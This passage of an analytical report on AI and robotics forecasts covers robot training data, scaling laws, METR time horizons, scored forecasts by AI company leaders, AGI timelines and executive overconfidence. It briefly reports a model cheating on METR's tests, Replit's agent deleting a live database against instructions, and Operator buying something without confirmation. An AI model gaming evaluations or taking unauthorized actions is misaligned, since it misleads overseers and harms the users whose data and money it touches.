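Nvidia's collection is still almost 900 times smaller than Goldberg's figure for language and images. But *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training sets of language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, robot developers would close the gap in about five years rather than 100,000, though this is optimistic because someone has to record every additional hour.

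Recordings of people seem to help robots learn. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased the human video in steps from zero to 7,831 hours. The robot's success rate rose at every step, though the study tested only four tasks, 20 times each. In *EgoScale* (2026), the model's error in predicting hand movements fell steadily as the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and real robots performed better as the error fell. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that a robot learned to serve bread better from 30 minutes of human video (95% success) than from 30 minutes of remote operation (65%).

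The most impressive results come from Generalist, a company with a product to sell. In April 2026 it reported that its GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for one trained without the human data. Each task needed about an hour of robot data. One robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, and another folded 86 T-shirts without help.

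The formula for fatality-free miles also applies here. With 95% confidence, 1,800 successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 600, but 86 shirts in a row rule out only rates above about 1 in 29. This assumes that Generalist did not pick its best runs. The company says some tasks it tried did not reach 99% and others would need more than 99% to be useful.

Simulation is improving too. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, but Docca works for Nvidia, which makes simulation software.

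None of this fully answers Brooks because, as O'Shei notes, video of hands contains neither touch nor the forces in a robot's joints. But the evidence weakens the idea that robots have to gather all their experience themselves. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had already said that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

The data explanation has two other weaknesses. First, companies could have filmed people's hands in 2015, but they had no good method for learning from such video, so they lacked data partly because they didn't know how to use it. Second, the explanation fits self-driving cars badly. Tesla has been able to record driving from its customers' cars for about a decade, yet its chief executive's forecasts were further off than those of almost any competitor.

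### Distribution

Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it. A robot needs a factory, parts from many suppliers and mechanics who can repair it, and a robotaxi also needs permits.

Brooks thinks forecasters often confuse the speed of new ideas, the speed of hype and the speed at which a technology spreads. His example of a machine that spread unusually fast is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, an increase of about 13-fold, or 38% a year. ChatGPT grew 800-fold in three years, from 1 million users to 800 million.

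Slow distribution explains why self-driving cars are still rare, but not why most forecasts of when the first ones would arrive were wrong. It also doesn't explain the delay in robots that fold laundry, since the 2016 survey covered only what would be feasible. Today's humanoid makers can already build robots, but most of those robots don't yet do useful work.

Even for software, easy distribution doesn't guarantee adoption. Microsoft put speech recognition on every new Windows PC in 2007, but people kept typing. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. By that standard, machines have spread at a fairly normal speed, and it is ChatGPT's unusually fast growth that needs explaining.

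### Moravec's paradox and Mitchell's fallacies

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that the senses and movement have been evolving for about a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People can therefore fold a shirt without noticing how hard the task is, while mathematics feels hard to them because they have little natural ability for it.

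Researchers in 2016 expected robots too early and mathematical AI too late. If Moravec is right, forecasters will make both mistakes when they judge a task by how hard it feels.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, made a broader argument about why people are overconfident about AI. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.
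- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which is the mistake Moravec described.
- They are misled by names. If programmers call a piece of software "understand", or call a test "reading comprehension", a program seems to have abilities that nobody has shown it to have.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and that a machine can have it without a body.

All four fallacies lead people to expect AI too early, so they describe the mistakes about household robots and self-driving cars well, but no one could have used them to predict that language AI would come early. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 that conversational companions, like self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, had proved harder than many people expected. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded sidewalk. ChatGPT came out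 about a year and a half later. One of her examples of the first fallacy was a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", which looks much more plausible now than it did then.

The paradox also has a mixed record. Researchers in 2016 could have used it to predict correctly that machines would master theorems before laundry. But it also suggests that running is hard, and robots learned to do that on time. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* adds that seeing was a standard example of a hard task until neural networks became much better at recognizing objects around 2012.

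According to the same essay, nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks, so it may not exist. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks where people and machines differ. Even if the paradox holds, it predicts only the order in which machines will master tasks, not when they will do so.

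The essay also suggests a rule that seems more useful, that AI may improve fastest where a computer can check millions of attempts quickly and accurately, as in chess, and more slowly where it can't, as in legal argument. This would explain why mathematics and programming came so early, since a program can check a proof or test code. It may also explain the running robots, because a simulator can immediately measure how far a robot got before it fell, while a neatly folded shirt is harder to check.

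### Scaling

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size. The error they measured was how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It fell along a smooth curve as the computing power used in training increased, provided that the model and its training data grew too:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. These reductions are small, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, could do many things its smaller predecessors could not. Potter quotes a 2020 essay by the blogger Gwern, who argued that intelligence might need only simple learning methods applied on a scale that was still out of reach.

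Few executives could have made this argument before 2020. The curve was not public, and the language models of 2016 could barely write a coherent paragraph, so there was little to extrapolate from. Executives would also have had to assume that someone would pay for thousands of times more computing power. The curve also doesn't show when particular abilities will appear, so an executive could have known that the error would fall by 11% without knowing whether the model would then pass a biology exam.

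That last difficulty was probably the most important, because researchers surveyed more than two years after the curve was published were still much too cautious in their forecasts. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that there was still debate about whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding.

Self-driving software also improved steadily, but more slowly. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon doubled every two to six months for software and reasoning. For Tesla's self-driving system, METR used a different method, based on how far the car drives between failures, and found a doubling about every 20 months.

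Over five years, a doubling every 20 months means an 8-fold improvement, while a doubling every four months means a 33,000-fold one. Someone who expected cars and language to improve at the same speed would have predicted progress too early for cars and too late for language. METR warns that its estimates are noisy, and its estimate for cars covers a single company.

### Long tasks for AI agents

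An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with many steps on its own, such as writing and testing a program. Of these explanations, reliability is the clearest reason to expect agents to spread more slowly than chatbots did, because their errors multiply from step to step, as robots' errors do. Distribution is a weaker reason, since agents reach users instantly but companies may take years to reorganize their work around them. Scaling and the ease of checking code both suggest that agents will keep getting better.

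Agents have in fact improved faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. By October 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The Decoder reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the figure is uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests, and METR (2026) says its horizon was about 11 hours or far more, depending on how the results are scored.

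A 16-hour horizon means that the agent fails half the time, which few employers would accept. For an 80% success rate, horizons are about five times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no figure for 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks. But if an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the figure follows from the 50% horizon:

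16 hours × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 14 minutes

That is 69 times shorter, or about six doublings. At one doubling every 129 days, agents would take a little over two years to do reliably what they now do half the time. At one doubling every 20 months, the pace of Tesla's software, the same improvement would take ten years. The need for reliability can therefore delay cars by a decade but agents by only a few years.

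The real delay for agents is probably longer, because mistakes become more common as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of a long task but 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from an error.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds that reliability falls faster than the simple calculation predicts, and attributes this to clustered errors. A rising error rate is a better explanation, because clustering alone should make reliability fall more slowly than predicted. If an agent makes 100 errors in 100 tasks, and all of them occur in ten tasks, the other 90 have no errors.

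Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Accuracy had risen a lot, but reliability had risen only a little. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. But newer models were better at judging how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules.

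The finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because the reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy. One part measures consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Agents can therefore become much more useful without scoring higher on consistency.

In 2026 people used agents most where someone or something checked the result. Programmers, for example, can read the code and run tests. Letting agents act alone is riskier. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm. In their simulated customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds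 alone needs it to be right nearly every time, while a programmer can already save time with one that is right nine times in ten.

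## Forecasts by AI company leaders that have since come due

Since 2023, leaders of AI companies have predicted what agents and other AI systems would do by specific dates, often only a year or two ahead, so many of those dates have passed. Such a forecast can be about ability (some system can do the work), adoption (most of the people concerned use it) or an economic effect, such as higher output or fewer jobs. "AI will write most code", for example, is about adoption, because people may keep writing code that a model could have written.

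Five of these forecasts meet the scoring rule and have a verdict:

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Mar 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Open | at least 1.5 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Jan 2025 | Meta and others probably have an AI in 2025 that works like a mid-level engineer | Late (about May 2026) | 1.4 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Late at Anthropic (by Sept 2026); open for code in general | about 3; at least 3.4 |
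| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights likely arrive in 2026 | Hit | 0.9 or less |
| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | AI can make very small discoveries in 2026 | Hit | 0.9 or less |

The median slip ratio for these forecasts is 1.4, compared with at least 1.8 for driverless cars and 1.9 for Gates's forecasts about speech. But there are only five of them, and the two hits concern the same ability.

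Two more forecasts come due on 31 December 2026 and will probably fail. The blogger Jessica Taylor (jessicata) lists both in a yearly review of AI predictions. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would come that year or "next year for sure". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expected AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. The time horizons METR has measured on software tasks are hours long. If both forecasts fail, two out of seven will have been correct.

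### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. This report does not count the twelve-month statement because he said "may". A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left that word out and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code a year later. Reporters had similarly made Gates's forecast about keyboards sound more certain than it was.

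Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The most favorable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, and even then the forecast was bold, because Claude had written only a few percent of that code until February 2025. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated Claude's share at about 50% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared code. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, based this partly on private conversations with employees. It thought that some teams had reached 90%, and that the whole company might have too if one also counted scripts that are run once and discarded.

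Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News articles repeated the first answer.

Anthropic later published better figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. This count is cautious because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the rest came from other programs rather than people. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90% for September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so this figure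 deserves more trust than a remark in an interview.

Anthropic therefore reached 90% about a year after Amodei's deadline, 14 to 19 months after he made the forecast. Redwood, which had criticized the forecast, expected 9 to 15 months, so Redwood may have been slightly too optimistic as well.

For programmers in general, the forecast is still far from true. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said agents wrote about 47% of their code with no human writing. That figure is probably a little high, because the average shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Scaled down to 100%, the agents' share is 42%. Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than four fifths of their code, with 32–35% doing so in East Asia and around 16% in Europe.

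Large technology companies are ahead of the average. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar expected AI's share to be 65% in 2027, even counting code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

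Zuckerberg made a more modest forecast in April 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI research, and added, "I don't mean autocomplete." The 18 months ended in October 2026. AI's share of new code passed 50% at both Google and Anthropic well before then, so it probably did at Meta too, but the forecast can't be judged without a figure from Meta.

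### Mid-level engineers, agents and research interns

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Zuckerberg forecast an AI that works like a mid-level engineer. Whether he was right depends on what such an engineer does. In Anthropic's description of a typical career, a new employee fixes a button that someone else has reported as broken, while a more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and works out the method alone. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded about 26% of the time in late 2025 and 76% in May 2026.

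By that standard, AI reached the level of a mid-level engineer about five months later than forecast. The date is uncertain because another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and staff chose which tasks to give Claude. A standard that required success more than three times out of four would give a later date.

In the same month as Zuckerberg, Altman wrote in the essay *Reflections* that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" excludes this forecast from the count, but it can still be checked. Agents that could write and test code did go on sale in 2025, but adoption was slower, even at Altman's own company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and until June all the agents together ran for fewer hours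 than the researchers worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Willison also calls 2026 the year this way of programming "really took off".

Altman also hedged his statement about an AI research intern. In October 2025 he said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also presented both as goals. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal.

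OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Earlier in the year, the goal was a system that could handle tasks of that length "independently", according to a summary of the article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The published figures don't show that OpenAI met this stricter goal, because in the six months before the announcement people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's newer definition is still reasonable, since a human intern also gets a lot of help.

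Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that AI is good at carrying out research and weaker at choosing what to do. In April 2026 its agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The measure of success was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, designing every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

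In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would do next. Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries were, if anything, too cautious. The company expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A rival's model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than a year before 2028 began. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2025. Jessicata correctly marked this as false, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis,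 which is one of the seven, came less than eleven months after the deadline.

### Output, jobs and revenue

A common view is that AI leaders are roughly right about abilities and much too early about economic effects. Their forecasts about programming fit this quite well:

| Forecast | Ability | Adoption | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI engineer in 2025 | About five months late | Agents write less than half of code in mid-2026 | Coding is faster, but firms' output grows less |
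| Altman: agents in the workforce in 2025 | On time for programming | About half a year late at OpenAI | As above |
| Amodei: 90% of code by September 2025 | About a month late on some Anthropic teams | A year late at Anthropic, open elsewhere | No dated claim |
| Altman: research intern by September 2026 | On time by OpenAI's definition | Widespread at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Altman and OpenAI: discoveries in 2026 | On time or early | No dated claim | No dated claim |
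| Musk: AI smarter than any human in 2025 | Not yet | No dated claim | No dated claim |

The best evidence on output comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and meetings. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into the amount of software the firms produced or the number of people they employed. With agents, code review was the obstacle, because reviews took longer and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

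Anthropic has met the same obstacle. It attributes this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes 45 times as fast. The whole job then becomes about 1.96 times as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.96).

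The figure of 45 comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which reports that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, since the two comparisons start from different years and nobody knows the true share of time spent on coding. But it shows how the amount of code can increase much more than the results do.

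People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it, but the company thinks the true figure was lower. In METR's experiment with tools from early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. A follow-up in February 2026 found tentative signs that newer tools speed people up, though many programmers now run several agents at once, which makes their working time hard to record.

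AI companies' revenue grew much faster than expected. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast only about half of what it reached at the end of 2025. A Europa Press headline puts Anthropic's revenue at around 15 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $60 billion a year if the figure is in dollars, and more if it is in euros. Even the lower figure is roughly twice the yearly rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined nine months earlier. Customers are therefore paying for AI sooner than forecasters expected, whether or not their own output has risen.

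No job forecast by these leaders with a firm date has come due, so nobody can yet say whether their forecasts are too early. The most alarming came from Amodei, who told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That forecast is hedged with "could" and runs until 2030. He has been more reassuring about programmers, at least for now. In Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, he says that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", because they can edit, supervise and do the hardest tenth. In March 2025 he had expected AI to take over those remaining tasks eventually, but gave no date.

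### Dates for AGI

Leaders also give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but they differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

| Speaker | What has to arrive | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people can typically do | 2011: 50% by 2028, for roughly human-level AI | Nov 2026: 65% before 2028 |
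| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | All human cognitive abilities, including inventing new scientific theories | 2025: between 2028 and 2030 | Oct 2026: between late 2028 and late 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | Mar 2024: 2025 | Jan 2026: 2027 at the latest |

Legg's forecast has hardly changed in over fifteen years. In December 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 the average of his estimates. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, based largely on the growth of computing power. Digg reported that by November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

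Keeping the same date for so long is itself a change of mind, because each year without AGI should push the expected date back unless there is good news. A log-normal curve, a bell curve stretched toward later years, fits Legg's three points from 2011 well. It gives a 46% chance of AGI by now and 50% by the start of 2028. If the only news since 2011 were that AGI had not arrived, the chance of its arriving before 2028 would be

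(0.50 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.07

or 7%, and the date with even odds would have moved to about 2036. Legg's figure is 65%, so he has become far more confident since 2011. If minimal AGI arrives as late as 2030, his forecast from 2011 will still have a slip ratio of only about 1.1, better than almost any other forecast by an insider. It could also turn out to be badly wrong, and his latest figure leaves a 35% chance that he will miss 2028.

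Hassabis told The Free Press Journal in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but his dates had changed little. In 2025 he had put AGI "probably like 3-5 years away", or 2028 to 2030. His October 2026 forecast of two to three years means late 2028 to late 2029, a narrower range around the same middle. He sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg, which may explain why his date is later. In 2025 he said that an AGI should be able to come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, "not just prove existing ones". AI has since helped to prove the existing one, which would not be enough to meet his standard. He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity.

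Musk has repeatedly pushed back his date for AI that is smarter than humans. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he named 2025, in 2025 he named 2026, and at Davos in January 2026 he said it might happen that year and would happen no later than 2027. Between March 2024 and January 2026, the latest date he gave moved back by two years. As with self-driving, his earliest forecast may prove the least wrong. If AI passes his test at the end of 2027, the slip ratio will be 1.5 for his 2020 forecast and about 2.1 for his 2024 one.

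It is harder to judge whether AI has already passed Musk's test than whether a car can drive with nobody at the wheel. Jessicata called the forecast for 2025 "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. No human mathematician could match everything that models proved in 2026. Yet Legg, whose test is much easier than Musk's, still says minimal AGI is yet to come.

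Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said he was 70–80% confident that models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields, and able to do any remote work, would arrive within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. That same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, two years or more before Amodei's latest date. The company's description required Nobel-level intelligence in most disciplines, the ability to work on complex tasks for days or weeks, and some way of acting on the physical world.

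Anthropic will probably miss its earlier date, though perhaps not by much. In mid-2026 it still saw "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Anthropic says in its prospectus that AI may soon make progress dramatically faster, but this would depend on future models. In the 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". A two-year forecast that comes true two years late has a slip ratio of 2.

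OpenAI's Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, but he didn't define AGI. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that AI will match people in every respect by 2028 but thinks it can transform the world without doing so, according to the summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

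### The skeptics' record

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a startup in late 2025. He is also an insider, but he doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI. Most of his claims are about what such models will never do, so the claims have no deadline, and a single success by a model proves them wrong.

| Skeptic | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
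|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | Wrong by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors pile up in long answers, and no fix is possible without a redesign | Wrong for many long tasks |
| LeCun, Jan 2025 | Within three to five years, nobody sensible will build AI mainly on today's kind of language model | Not due until 2030 |
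| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will do more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Hit |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | In 2026, humanoids for the home will be "all demo and very little product" | Holding so far |

LeCun said in a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because he thought no text explains something so obvious. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. Its training data may have included discussions of his example, but models also answer new versions of it.

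LeCun's argument about errors applies the formula for a robot's steps to words. At one error per thousand words, an answer of 10,000 words would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model can never notice and fix a mistake. Since 2024, companies have trained models to check their own reasoning and try again, and these models have written long proofs and working programs. The weakness LeCun identified is real, since agents still get worse as tasks grow longer, but it is not a permanent limit.

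His forecasts about the physical world have been more accurate. For years he has pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a child can clear a dinner table, while no robot can do either, and that is still true.

The first forecast by Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of AI companies, was easily correct by jessicata's count. She thought AI could perhaps do one of the ten tasks, understanding a book or film well enough to answer questions about it. A reader objected that Anthropic's best model at the time could probably also do a second, writing 10,000 lines of working code, but that is still fewer than the five needed to prove Marcus wrong. His forecast about home robots is too vague to score strictly, though 1X's reliance on remote operators is consistent with it.

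Marcus's two forecasts were safer than LeCun's claims because they only had to hold for about a year. Jessicata's own skeptical forecast was also short-term, but it failed. In 2023 she expected that models in 2025 would still fail at a puzzle asking for twenty words with certain repetitions, or at something similar that people find easy. By January 2026, two leading models had solved the puzzle on the first attempt. Most of the other forecasts about 2025 that she checked overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make bold short-term predictions are usually those who expect AI to be impressive.

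## How much weight to give an insider's timeline

Executives are too sure of their forecasts even when they have nothing to sell. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked financial executives at American companies every quarter from 2001 to 2011 what the stock market would return over the next year. Each executive gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the return would have landed between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

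The executives' ranges for stock market returns were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas a range that covered 80% of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide. The crash of 2008 surprised nearly everyone, but even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell within the ranges. Executives who gave too narrow a range for the stock market also did so for their own companies' projects. Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to each survey answered, so the sample may not be typical.

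*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added six more years of surveys, and the executives did even worse, with 24% of returns inside their ranges. They were badly calibrated but not biased, since their average forecast was about 5.0% and the market returned 5.0%. They also learned little from their mistakes. After a miss, they typically widened their next range by 2 points, and by the ninth miss they no longer widened it.

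The width of a leader's range is therefore an unreliable guide to how uncertain the forecast is. Hassabis's range for AGI, for example, is only a year wide, from late 2028 to late 2029.

### Founders' optimism about their own projects

Founders are biased as well as too sure. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put it at ten in ten. Earlier research suggested that fewer than half of businesses keep the same owner for more than five years, but that comparison is a little unfair because an owner who sells at a profit has also succeeded. Better evidence of bias is that the owners gave themselves an average of 8.1 chances in ten, but businesses like theirs only 5.9. Owners with little preparation were as confident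 as those who were well prepared.

*Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026) compares the plans in 17 million US business applications with what happened. On average, applicants overestimated how many people they would employ, mainly because many who planned to hire never hired anyone. But those who started hiring as planned usually employed more people than they had expected. Technology forecasts have a similar pattern. Six of the nine forecasts executives made about their own driverless cars and services are still open, while OpenAI's staff underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be once it existed.

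In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher asked 6,594 American firms to predict their sales through a payments company over the next three months, then checked the answers against that company's records. A founder or the chief executive gave 94% of the answers. Only 18% of the forecasts were within 10% of the true figure, and the average forecast was 16% too high. The firms had six employees on average, and large companies often have professional forecasters, so the errors at Google or Tesla may be smaller. But next quarter's sales should be much easier to predict than when a new machine will be ready.

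People without a business also underestimate how long their projects will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. The true ratio was higher, because the average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Even when the students imagined that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6 days on average.

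But their predictions were still useful, because students who named later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Anyone who knew about the bias could have multiplied each prediction by 1.6 and had a fairly good forecast. In another of the experiments, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. The fallacy isn't universal, though. *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take.

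### What leaders gain from an early date

A chief executive has several reasons to name an early date. Investors will pay more for a company whose product is two years away than for one whose product is ten years away, which helps a startup raise money and a listed company keep its share price up. Engineers prefer to join the project that seems likely to finish first. A rival may give up or rush out a worse product. The consequences of missing the date come years later, when someone else may have to deal with them. Fields, for example, lost his job at Ford in 2017, four years before the driverless car he had promised was due.

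To test how much of founders' optimism would go away if they were paid for accuracy, Bloom and colleagues offered some firms up to $400 for an accurate forecast. In the group offered the most, average optimism fell by about three quarters, so those founders could apparently make less optimistic forecasts when they wanted to. But each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the error varied from firm to firm and didn't come from shared optimism. Better incentives would therefore remove much of the bias in leaders' forecasts but leave most of the error.

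The size of the bias also depends on who makes the forecast. Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021) studied revenue forecasts that entrepreneurs had given privately to their investors. Founders overestimated revenue by 15% on average and hired chief executives by 27%, according to Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*. The school attributes the difference to founders worrying more about the long-term consequences of disappointing people. Optimism did not help either group raise more money. The school warns investors against discounting everyone's forecasts by the same amount.

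Ben-David and colleagues say that overconfident managers take large risks, so they tend either to reach the top or to lose their jobs. A company's leader may therefore be more overconfident than its staff regardless of incentives, even if nobody exaggerates on purpose.

### What the law allows leaders to predict

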